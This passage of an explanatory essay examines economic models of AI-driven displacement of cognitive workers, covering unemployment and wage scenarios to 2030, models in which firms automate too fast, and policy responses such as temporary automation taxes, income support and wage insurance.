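| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
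| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

Without AI, unemployment would be 3.8 percent overall and 2.9 percent among cognitive workers. The effect of the modest scenario would therefore not be noticeable in the unemployment statistics. In the extreme scenario, unemployment would be higher than after the 2008 financial crisis, when the annual rate peaked just below 10 percent. Korinek and colleagues also ran each person's answers from the survey of American adults through the model, and the median unemployment rate was 4.6 percent, close to the rate in the substantial scenario.

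Pilossoph's point about movement in both directions helps explain the jump between the substantial and extreme scenarios. In the US, about 260,000 unemployed people a month move between cognitive and other occupations when they find work, roughly half in each direction. In the substantial scenario, cognitive occupations lose about four million jobs in three and a half years, or 95,000 a month. That could happen without more people changing groups, if about 178,000 a month left cognitive work and 83,000 entered it. In the extreme scenario, cognitive occupations lose about 22 million jobs, or 520,000 a month, which is twice the normal movement in both directions combined. Unemployment still rises in the substantial scenario, partly because Korinek and colleagues assume that changing groups becomes harder.

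The substantial scenario also requires hardly any layoffs. For every 100,000 people in the labour force, cognitive occupations lose about 55 jobs a month on average, while around 380 cognitive workers leave their jobs in a normal month. Firms can make the whole reduction by not replacing some of the workers who leave. The extra unemployment would fall on people looking for cognitive work. This resembles the decline in hiring of young programmers that payroll records already show.

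### One month in the extreme scenario

The paper reports totals for 2030 rather than monthly flows, but applying its equations to those totals gives approximate flows for January 2030. For every 100,000 people in the labour force, about 46,800 have cognitive jobs and 41,300 have other jobs. The rest are unemployed, of whom about 10,200 last worked in cognitive occupations and 1,700 in others.

The cognitive wage is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, but it would have to be about 30 percent lower to keep everyone employed. At the actual wage, firms want about 570 fewer cognitive workers than they have. About 150 people quit, half the normal number, because other jobs are so hard to find. Firms replace none of them and lay off another 420.

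Other occupations are short of nearly 10,000 workers. They post about 8,600 openings to replace people who have quit and fill half of the shortage, with some extra because employers don't expect to fill every opening. Since μ is 0.04, the 10,200 unemployed cognitive workers count as only about 410 searchers for these jobs. Adding the 1,700 people with experience gives a search effort of about 2,110, and the matching function yields about 1,420 hires. Only about 280 of those hires are cognitive workers, so a cognitive worker's chance of finding a job that month is 2.7 percent, compared with about 21 percent in normal times.

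| People per 100,000 in the labour force | Start of month | Change | End of month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, cognitive | 46,800 | −570 | 46,230 |
| Employed, other | 41,300 | +280 | 41,580 |
| Unemployed, last job cognitive | 10,200 | +290 | 10,490 |
| Unemployed, last job other | 1,700 | 0 | 1,700 |

Unemployment rises by about 0.3 percentage points in a single month, so the 11.9 percent in the table of results is not a peak. Unemployment would keep rising into 2030 if AI kept spreading at the same pace.

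The search discount matters most in this calculation. With the same layoffs and openings but the normal discount of 0.17, about 1,060 cognitive workers would have found jobs that month instead of 280, and unemployment would have fallen.

Korinek and colleagues give two reasons to think the discount is below 0.17 for many people displaced by AI. First, unemployed sales and office workers find work outside cognitive occupations 28 percent of the time, but managers and professionals do so only 10 percent of the time, which implies a discount of about 0.09 for them. Second, changing groups is presumably harder when a large part of a group searches at once. The substantial scenario's 0.08 is close to the figure for managers and professionals, while the extreme scenario's 0.04 is a guess at the effect of millions of people searching at once.

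### If wages fall more slowly

How fast wages fall determines whether cognitive workers lose mainly pay or mainly jobs. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different amounts of wage rigidity.

| Share of the wage gap left after a year | None | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | −42.2 percent | −11.5 percent | −2.9 percent | +2.8 percent |
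| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −1.3 percent | −21.5 percent | −25.9 percent | −28.5 percent |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6 percent | 17.9 percent | 21.7 percent | 24.0 percent |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1 percent | 11.9 percent | 13.9 percent | 15.2 percent |

When wages adjust immediately, unemployment is below its normal level. Nearly all cognitive workers keep their jobs at much lower pay, and understaffed occupations quickly hire anyone who looks for work there. Roughly the same has happened to freelance translators. Their rates have fallen by half in some fields, and many keep working, though plenty have lost work. When wages barely adjust, 24 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed, and those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI.

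The 50 percent figure is a judgement between two kinds of evidence. Studies of people who stay in their jobs suggest a figure near 90 percent, while the wages of new hires adjust almost at once. Korinek and colleagues argue that rigidity weakens when a shock is large and visible, noting that cuts in nominal pay became common in 2009 and 2020. If they are wrong, and pay is as rigid as it is for people who stay in their jobs, overall unemployment in the extreme scenario is about 15 percent. In the substantial scenario, the same change raises unemployment only from 4.6 to 5.2 percent, because few people have to move.

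### What the model leaves out

The model divides workers into only two groups, and the cognitive group includes teachers and nurses as well as programmers and clerks. In the month above, cognitive employers post no openings, so schools and hospitals hire nobody. That overstates unemployment, since a displaced programmer could in reality become a maths teacher. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the model to the public, gives nursing as an example of a less exposed job that displaced coders might take, although the technical paper counts nurses as cognitive workers.

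In the milder scenarios, the same simplification probably understates unemployment. A paralegal looking for work as a sales manager faces no disadvantage in the model, because both jobs are cognitive. Many people displaced by AI would have to make moves like this.

Driving is among the occupations expected to absorb displaced office workers. Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. In the extreme scenario, employers outside cognitive work compete for drivers and pay them far more than they would without AI. In San Francisco and Wuhan, however, robotaxis are already taking trips from human drivers. If machines took over driving and warehouse work as quickly as office work, occupations outside cognitive work would have fewer openings and more unemployment among their own workers.

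Unemployment doesn't reduce demand in the model. In a real economy, a family that loses a salary spends less, so shops and restaurants hire fewer people. This effect could be large when one in eight workers is unemployed. The model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres. That demand could offset the lost spending for a while, but it creates jobs for builders and electricians more than for the people who lost office jobs.

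The model adds new entrants to the labour force to the two groups and the unemployed in proportion to their sizes, so it can't show graduates having more trouble than others in finding a first job. It also keeps everyone in the labour force, although some displaced workers would retire or stop looking, which would lower the measured unemployment rate without giving anyone a job. Because the model leaves out the pay that people lose by changing occupation, the 18 percent of cognitive workers who are unemployed in the extreme scenario are only some of those who lose out.

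Some of the economists whom Anthropic asked to comment on the model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Bessen similarly argues that cheaper production creates jobs when demand is elastic enough. The model rules this out by setting σ at 0.5, though published estimates range from below one to above one. A higher value would help workers whom AI assists, but it would matter less in the extreme scenario, where AI does 90 percent of its work without them. Most of the shift in that scenario comes from the assumptions about how much work AI automates and how few new tasks appear.

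Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Anthropic says the scenario would probably require fast adoption and AI systems that improve themselves. Annual growth of 15 percent would also require the capital stock to be 56 percent larger in 2030 than without AI. If capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns as the paper assumes, GDP rises by 21 percent instead of 32, and the average wage ends up 9 percent below its path without AI instead of 10 percent above it.

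Anthropic's economics team built the model, and the company sells the technology whose effects the model describes. Predicting large effects could make its product look powerful or invite regulation, so the direction of any bias is unclear. According to the paper, its conclusions don't necessarily represent Anthropic's views. The company's economists have disagreed with its leadership before. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of the paper's five co-authors, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, in tension with Amodei's warnings. The equations and inputs are public, so readers can change any assumption they distrust.

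### How other models compare

Models from Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and the International Monetary Fund predict higher productivity and a small rise in unemployment during the transition, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. Korinek and colleagues also find a small rise, unless AI automates work very quickly and changing occupations becomes much harder. The forecasters may disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how labour markets work.

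In Fofanah's simulation, reduced hiring alone raises unemployment by 9.2 percentage points. The increase is 0.8 points in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, which also involves hardly any layoffs. Their figures are a better guide to the size of the effect in the US, because their model fits normal job flows to US data and lets other occupations expand as cognitive work shrinks.

The model in *Too fast to adjust* varies the speed of adoption without changing how many people AI eventually displaces. Korinek and colleagues' faster scenarios also automate more work, create fewer new tasks and make it harder to change occupations, so their results can't show how much unemployment the extreme scenario would cause if the same changes took ten years instead of less than four.

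In the modest scenario, unemployment rises by only 0.1 percentage points by 2030, while Ahn and Carollo estimate that the natural rate has already risen by about 0.2 points since late 2022. Their estimate is very uncertain, but if it is right and AI caused most of the increase, the scenario is already too optimistic, as some of Anthropic's reviewers suspected.

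## Models in which automation runs too fast

A firm deciding whether to automate a job weighs its own costs and savings. It has no reason to count the months its former employees spend looking for work, or the longer searches of others who want the same vacancies. Firms can therefore automate faster than is good for society, even if everyone will be better off in the end. Economists have modelled several ways this could happen, and most of their models imply that governments should slow automation temporarily.

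### Queues for retraining

In *Too fast to adjust*, the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati keeps the eventual amount of automation fixed and changes only the speed. The February 2026 version describes adoption with a logistic curve, written as a rate of change:

da/dt = κ × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the fraction of the eventual automation that has already happened, and κ is the speed of adoption. If machines eventually take over a share ī of all jobs, they displace ī × κ × a × (1 − a) of the workforce per year. This is largest when a is one half, so:

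peak inflow = ī × κ ÷ 4

Suppose machines eventually take over a fifth of all jobs, so ī is 0.2.

| Speed (κ) | Years from 10 percent of eventual adoption to half | Peak inflow, share of workforce a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 percent |
| 1 | 2.2 | 5 percent |
| 2 | 1.1 | 10 percent |

In the US, 2.5 percent of the labour force a year is about 4.3 million people. Employers displaced about 2.5 million a year from 2023 to 2025.

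In the model, displaced workers retrain for occupations that machines can't take over. Some succeed, and others leave the labour force for good. More leave when workers join the queue for retraining faster than others finish, and when the influx of retrained workers lowers pay in the remaining occupations.

In Levy Yeyati's model, faster adoption raises peak unemployment and makes more people leave the labour force permanently. It lowers pay in the remaining occupations at first but raises it later, because fewer people complete the move into them. In the paper's example, the two wage paths cross after about 33 years, and pay ends up 15 percent below its starting level under fast adoption and 20 percent below it under slow adoption. High wages can therefore partly reflect how many people have left the labour force. The model has a single best speed of adoption, which firms exceed because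 none of them bears the harm from the longer queue, the permanent exits or the lower pay of workers already in the remaining occupations.

### What the best speed depends on

The fourth result holds only if the gains from automation level off. In the table, doubling the speed from 0.5 to 1 brings the halfway point forward by 2.2 years and adds 2.5 percentage points to the peak inflow. Doubling it again brings the halfway point forward by only 1.1 years and adds 5 points. If faster adoption also led to better AI or new products, output would keep growing and the best speed would be higher.

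The model assumes that the speed of automation doesn't change the amount of work that machines eventually take over. If faster AI progress also raised that amount, the best speed would be lower, because more people would have to retrain.

The result also depends on permanent exit from the labour force costing society more per year than unemployment does. Otherwise, the best speed of automation might be no lower than the speed firms choose. In reality, some people who leave the labour force come back, and permanent exit is more plausible for people in their late fifties and sixties than for young programmers.

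The basic model also makes fast adoption look worse than it probably is because it leaves out new tasks and the extra demand for human work that comes from higher output. When Levy Yeyati adds new tasks, the best speed of adoption rises. But even if new tasks start appearing quickly, there must be enough of them in total to employ the people who retrain.

The February version has no real limit on retraining either. The number of people who finish rises in proportion to the number waiting, so a long queue discourages people without slowing anyone down. The November version adds a ceiling:

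completions per year = Z × (1 − e^(−ρ × U ÷ Z))

U is the number of displaced workers in the queue, and Z is the most people the economy can retrain and place in a year. ρ is the rate at which workers are retrained and placed when there is no queue. In records from American training programmes, it is 1.26 a year, or about nine and a half months per person. Suppose Z is 2.6 percent of the workforce. If 1 percent of the workforce is in the queue, about 1 percent of the workforce is retrained and placed per year, so the wait is about a year. If 5 percent is in the queue, only 2.4 percent is retrained and placed per year, and the wait is about two years.

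### How large the gains have to be

The November version no longer claims that there is a single best speed. It compares two transitions in which machines eventually do 35 percent of the work. Adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual level over 14.6 years in one and 4.4 years in the other. With a ceiling of 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, the faster transition raises the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good from 8 to 26 percent.

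Faster automation also brings its benefits forward. The faster transition yields more market output than the slower one only if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 12 percent. The threshold falls to 7.2 percent if society values the free time of people who leave work at 58 percent of the pay they lose, a figure from an experiment with job applicants. OECD estimates imply gains of 4 to 9 percent over ten years, so the faster transition could be better or worse. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP rises by 32 percent, which would be far above either threshold, but part of that rise comes from extra capital, and Levy Yeyati subtracts the cost of capital from the gain.

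The thresholds are sensitive to both the share of work machines take over and retraining capacity. The welfare threshold is 7.2 percent if machines take over 35 percent of work, 3.8 percent if they take over 25 percent, and 9.9 percent if they take over 45 percent. Doubling retraining capacity lowers the threshold from 7.2 to 3.4 percent, and halving capacity raises it to 9 percent. Cutting capacity to a sixth brings the threshold back down to 7.6 percent, because many people then give up even under slow adoption, so slowing automation does less good.

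Nobody has measured the ceiling on how many workers can move into new jobs each year, by any route including ordinary hiring. At 2.6 percent of the American labour force, it would be about 4.5 million people. The main federal programme trained 37,119 laid-off workers in its 2024 programme year, so nearly all of the capacity would have to come from employers and from workers who make the move on their own.

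Levy Yeyati also estimates that a worker displaced at the peak of the slower transition costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, in addition to the worker's own loss. For a worker displaced five years later, the cost is 0.46 years, partly because the calculation discounts later losses. Employers that pay none of this cost have too little reason to delay automation.

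### Workers who cannot borrow

Automation can also be too fast without a queue. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, start from the fact that displaced workers' earnings fall sharply and then partly recover. These workers would like to borrow against their later earnings, but banks rarely lend to people without a job.

Suppose that postponing a project would give displaced workers $1,000 more this year but cost them $1,100 next year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the project should go ahead, and a worker who could borrow at that rate would agree. A worker who is behind on the rent and can't borrow might prefer the $1,000 now. Firms discount at the market interest rate, so they automate sooner than such workers would want, even if the workers know they will eventually benefit.

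Beraja and Zorzi find that a temporary tax on automation is worthwhile even when they choose welfare weights that remove any motive to redistribute. In their simple model, a tax combined with labour market programmes can make displaced workers better off without harming anyone else.

They then fit a more detailed model to the automation of routine American jobs since 1980. Without a tax, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best tax lengthens this to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5 percent of investment in automation, rises to about 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero after 25 years. It benefits workers in automated occupations as much as a 0.8 percent increase in their spending for life would. In this version, however, other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent.

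The overall gain from slowing automation is only 0.2 percent in the published version, down from 4 percent in the 2022 working paper. The published figure barely changes when workers have fewer savings or change occupation less often. But the gain was larger in experiments where the wage gap opened faster than it did after 1980, and AI may well open such gaps faster.

The result depends on how hard it is for displaced workers to cover their lost income. In the detailed model they can't borrow, but they can draw on savings, as Danish households have done after layoffs. If the government could give displaced workers enough money in the bad years, the reason for the tax would disappear.

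### Keeping up pay in the old jobs

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) focus on workers who stay in automated occupations because moving takes time. In their model, competition pushes these workers' pay down to the cost of the machine that can do the same job. If the machine costs $20 an hour, they earn $20 an hour. A 10 percent tax on the machine raises both its cost and their pay to $22.

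A small tax of this kind reduces output very little, because a 1 percent tax blocks only those uses of a machine that would have saved less than 1 percent. But everyone still in the occupation gets the higher pay. The lost output grows with the tax rate, and the benefit shrinks as people leave the occupation, so the best tax starts high and falls over time.

Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only about 2.7 percent of workers in routine jobs moved to unaffected work each year. At that rate, about three quarters would still be in routine jobs after ten years. They calculate that the best US tax on automating these jobs would have been 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, followed by a gradual reduction. The tax would have prevented the affected workers from losing the equivalent of 1 to 3 percent of their lifetime spending, and they might have gained up to 1 percent.

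The tax should be lower if workers can move quickly. If it encourages them to stay where they are, the government should phase it out sooner, and might have to subsidise the technology later to give them a reason to leave. The tax also helps workers much less when their losses are large. For American workers in industries exposed to Chinese imports, Lehr and Restrepo find lifetime losses of 9.5 to 12 percent, and a tariff of 5 to 10 percent only brings those losses below 9 percent. A modest tax would therefore do little for workers in an occupation that AI harms as much as imports harmed those industries.

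### Skills that only newcomers learn

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) assumes that people choose their skills before they start work and can't change them later. It uses "robots" to mean anything that replaces routine workers while making other workers more productive, which could include some AI.

The government in their model wants to support routine workers, but it can observe people's incomes and not their occupations. If it is generous to everyone with a low income, some highly paid people will work less to qualify. Taxing robots narrows the pay gap between routine and highly paid workers, which weakens that incentive and lets the government be more generous. Bill Gates has argued for a robot tax to replace the income tax that displaced workers would have paid. That argument does not apply in this model, because automation increases total tax revenue.

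In the 2020 version of the study, the best tax is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the third. It then falls to zero, because everyone with the old skills has retired and new workers need the pay gap as a reason to learn the new ones. The government has to commit to this schedule in advance. In every later decade it would be tempted to extend the tax to help the routine workers of that time, and young people who expected an extension would have less reason to train for other work.

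The tax lasts three decades because nobody in the model can retrain. In reality some people retrain, with mixed results, so the best tax would probably be smaller or end sooner.

In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) study why older workers so rarely change occupations. They compare how the American labour market adjusted to manufacturing innovations in the early twentieth century with how it adjusted to recent information technology. They argue that adjustment is slower when a technology mainly benefits occupations whose skills differ a lot from those used elsewhere. Few experienced workers then switch, and most of the change comes from young people entering those occupations. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that recent innovations in cognitive work strongly affected the occupations and training of younger generations but only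 weakly affected those of older ones.

Adjustment through new generations of workers is slow. If about 2 percent of workers retire each year and nobody replaces them in the old occupations, employment in those occupations takes about 35 years to halve. If another 2.7 percent move to other occupations each year, as in Lehr and Restrepo's estimate, it takes about 15 years. People change jobs more frequently than this, but often to work that uses similar skills. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario allows less than four years for such a change.

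This mechanism can also slow adoption. If firms need people with new skills to use a technology, they can't adopt it faster than those people arrive, and the productivity gains come late. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) raise this possibility for AI, along with greater inequality between generations. But firms don't need skilled newcomers to use an AI system that does a whole task by itself, so they can displace experienced workers long before the next generation has filled the new jobs.

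### The case against slowing down

Slowing automation delays its benefits, which can be large. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, AI raises GDP by 8.3 percent by 2030. If the gain levelled off there, delaying the whole path by a year would cost about 8 percent of one year's GDP. About 2.4 percent of workers have to leave cognitive occupations in that scenario. If each of them lost 2.8 years of earnings, as men laid off in deep slumps have, their total loss would be about 4 percent of a year's GDP. Even if a one-year delay prevented all of that loss, it would cost about twice as much as it saved.

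Labour's share of income also falls in that scenario, so total pay is only about 1 percent higher than it would be without AI. Most of the 8 percent goes to the owners of software, computers and other capital. Workers as a group would therefore lose little by waiting a year, unless the government taxed the gains and shared them out.

A government could also slow automation at the wrong time. The tax models set their rates using decades of data on what happened to routine workers, and Lehr and Restrepo's tax would have been highest from 1985 to 1995, long before those data existed. AI adoption figures so far fit a curve already at its midpoint about as well as one with years to go. A late tax delays the gains from automation after most affected workers have already lost their jobs, and announcing a tax in advance gives firms a reason to automate before it starts.

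If one country taxed AI, some work would move abroad. Its translation agencies would lose business to agencies elsewhere, because a client can send a text anywhere. Programming could move almost as easily. The tax models leave out this relocation, so they probably overstate what one country can achieve on its own. Driving is the easiest of the four occupations to protect, because robotaxi rides have to take place in the passenger's city and local permits already limit them.

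Taxing AI is also a clumsy way to discourage displacement. The models apply to technology that replaces workers, but the same AI subscription can replace one paralegal and help another. To tax only the replacement, the government would need firms to report how they use AI, and firms would have a reason to report every use as helping workers.

Rates of 5 to 10 percent might hardly slow AI in any case. Lehr and Restrepo assume that machines eventually save about 30 percent of costs, so a 10 percent tax removes a good part of the saving. But in the law firm example, AI that costs $10,000 a year replaces a paralegal who costs $90,000. A 10 percent tax adds only $1,000, and the rate would have to exceed 800 percent before the firm saved money by keeping the paralegal. Where AI is this cheap, a small tax would mostly raise money.

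Slowing the technology has even less support in these models than taxing it. In the case of routine jobs, Lehr and Restrepo find no gain from slower technical progress, even when the government doesn't tax automation. A tax raises revenue that the government can hand out, while slower progress makes production more expensive and raises no revenue.

*Optimal Taxes and Basic Income During an Episode of Automation* reaches the opposite conclusion on taxes. It finds that workers would be best off with lower taxes on capital and smaller transfers during the transition, followed by higher capital taxes in the long run. A plausible reason is that investment raises output and wages. The gain to workers is only 0.7 percent, though, so this is a weak argument for cutting taxes.

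### Taxes, income support and training places

The models that recommend a tax agree on its size and on ending it, although they give different reasons for it.

| Study | What the government taxes | Best tax |
|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Investment in automation | 5 percent at first, about 7 percent after ten years, zero after about 25 |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Use of automation technology | 7.5 to 10 percent for the first decade, then falling |
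| Guerreiro and colleagues | Robots | 5.1 percent in the first decade, 2.2 in the second, 0.6 in the third, then zero |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because all three studies draw on the same episode, the slow automation of routine American jobs.

A government could start by removing tax advantages for automation. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that the American system taxes labour too heavily compared with capital, which encourages firms to automate too much. They estimate that the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by 4 percent, and more modest reforms by 1 to 2 percent. Tax reform avoids most of the timing problem, since the case for it doesn't depend on how far AI has spread.

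Income support deals with the problem more directly than a tax. Lehr and Restrepo show that if the government could pay exactly the people whom automation had harmed, it would have no reason to tax the technology. But those people are hard to identify. The US has a programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, Trade Adjustment Assistance, but research that Lehr and Restrepo cite found that its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of earnings that workers lost to trade. Proving that AI caused a particular layoff would be even harder than proving that imports did. Support for everyone on a low income reaches more of the people harmed by automation, but it also goes to people who have chosen to work less. Lehr and Restrepo therefore recommend a more generous safety net together with a temporary tax.

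The form of support affects whether people keep looking for work. In the evidence Levy Yeyati uses, 9.3 percent of Americans unemployed for at least six months around the 2008 recession left the labour force each month. Ten more weeks of unemployment benefits reduced that share by about half a percentage point and had little effect on how quickly people found jobs. Disability benefits and early retirement pay people for leaving, so in the model they draw some workers out of the labour force when the queue is long.

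In the February model, more retraining capacity raises the optimal speed of automation, so a country that builds it early has less reason to slow firms down. Firms can also shorten the queue for training places by retraining their own staff for other work. But capacity helps only if training leads to jobs, and public programmes have a mixed record. Levy Yeyati treats the number of workers who successfully move to new jobs as something a government can buy, but it depends partly on whether employers are hiring.

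### Wage insurance

Wage insurance tops up the pay of displaced workers who move to lower-paid jobs. It provides money in the early years, when the workers in Beraja and Zorzi's model need it most, and only people who find work receive it. It would also make staying in the queue in Levy Yeyati's model more attractive, because the job at the end would pay more.

Trade Adjustment Assistance has included wage insurance for workers aged 50 or over. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. Hyman, Kovak and Leive used the age limit to measure the insurance's effect in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). Eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The programme also paid for itself, because people who returned to work sooner paid more tax and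 claimed fewer benefits.

This is encouraging, but it comes from older workers who lost jobs to trade while most other employers were still hiring. If demand fell across a whole field, displaced workers could have fewer jobs to take. Insurance may also lead some people to accept a poor job quickly when a longer search would have found a better one, although longer searches seem to raise later pay only a little.

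American wage insurance payments were small compared with the losses. A worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 got $7,500 a year and reached the $10,000 limit after 16 months. If the lower pay lasted six years, the worker lost $90,000, and the insurance covered a ninth of it. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 for the average worker in an automated occupation to help as much as their tax does. In their model, more than half of workers start out in such occupations, so the cost would be many times what the US has spent on trade assistance.

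Wage insurance, which pays only people who have lost a job and taken a lower-paid one, would cost much less. If machines displaced 4.3 million Americans a year, the peak in the slowest row of the first table, and each claimed $10,000, it would cost $43 billion a year. Even an AI tax too small to slow adoption could cover part of that. But wage insurance does nothing for people who can't find any job, and in a very fast transition they could be most of the people who need help.
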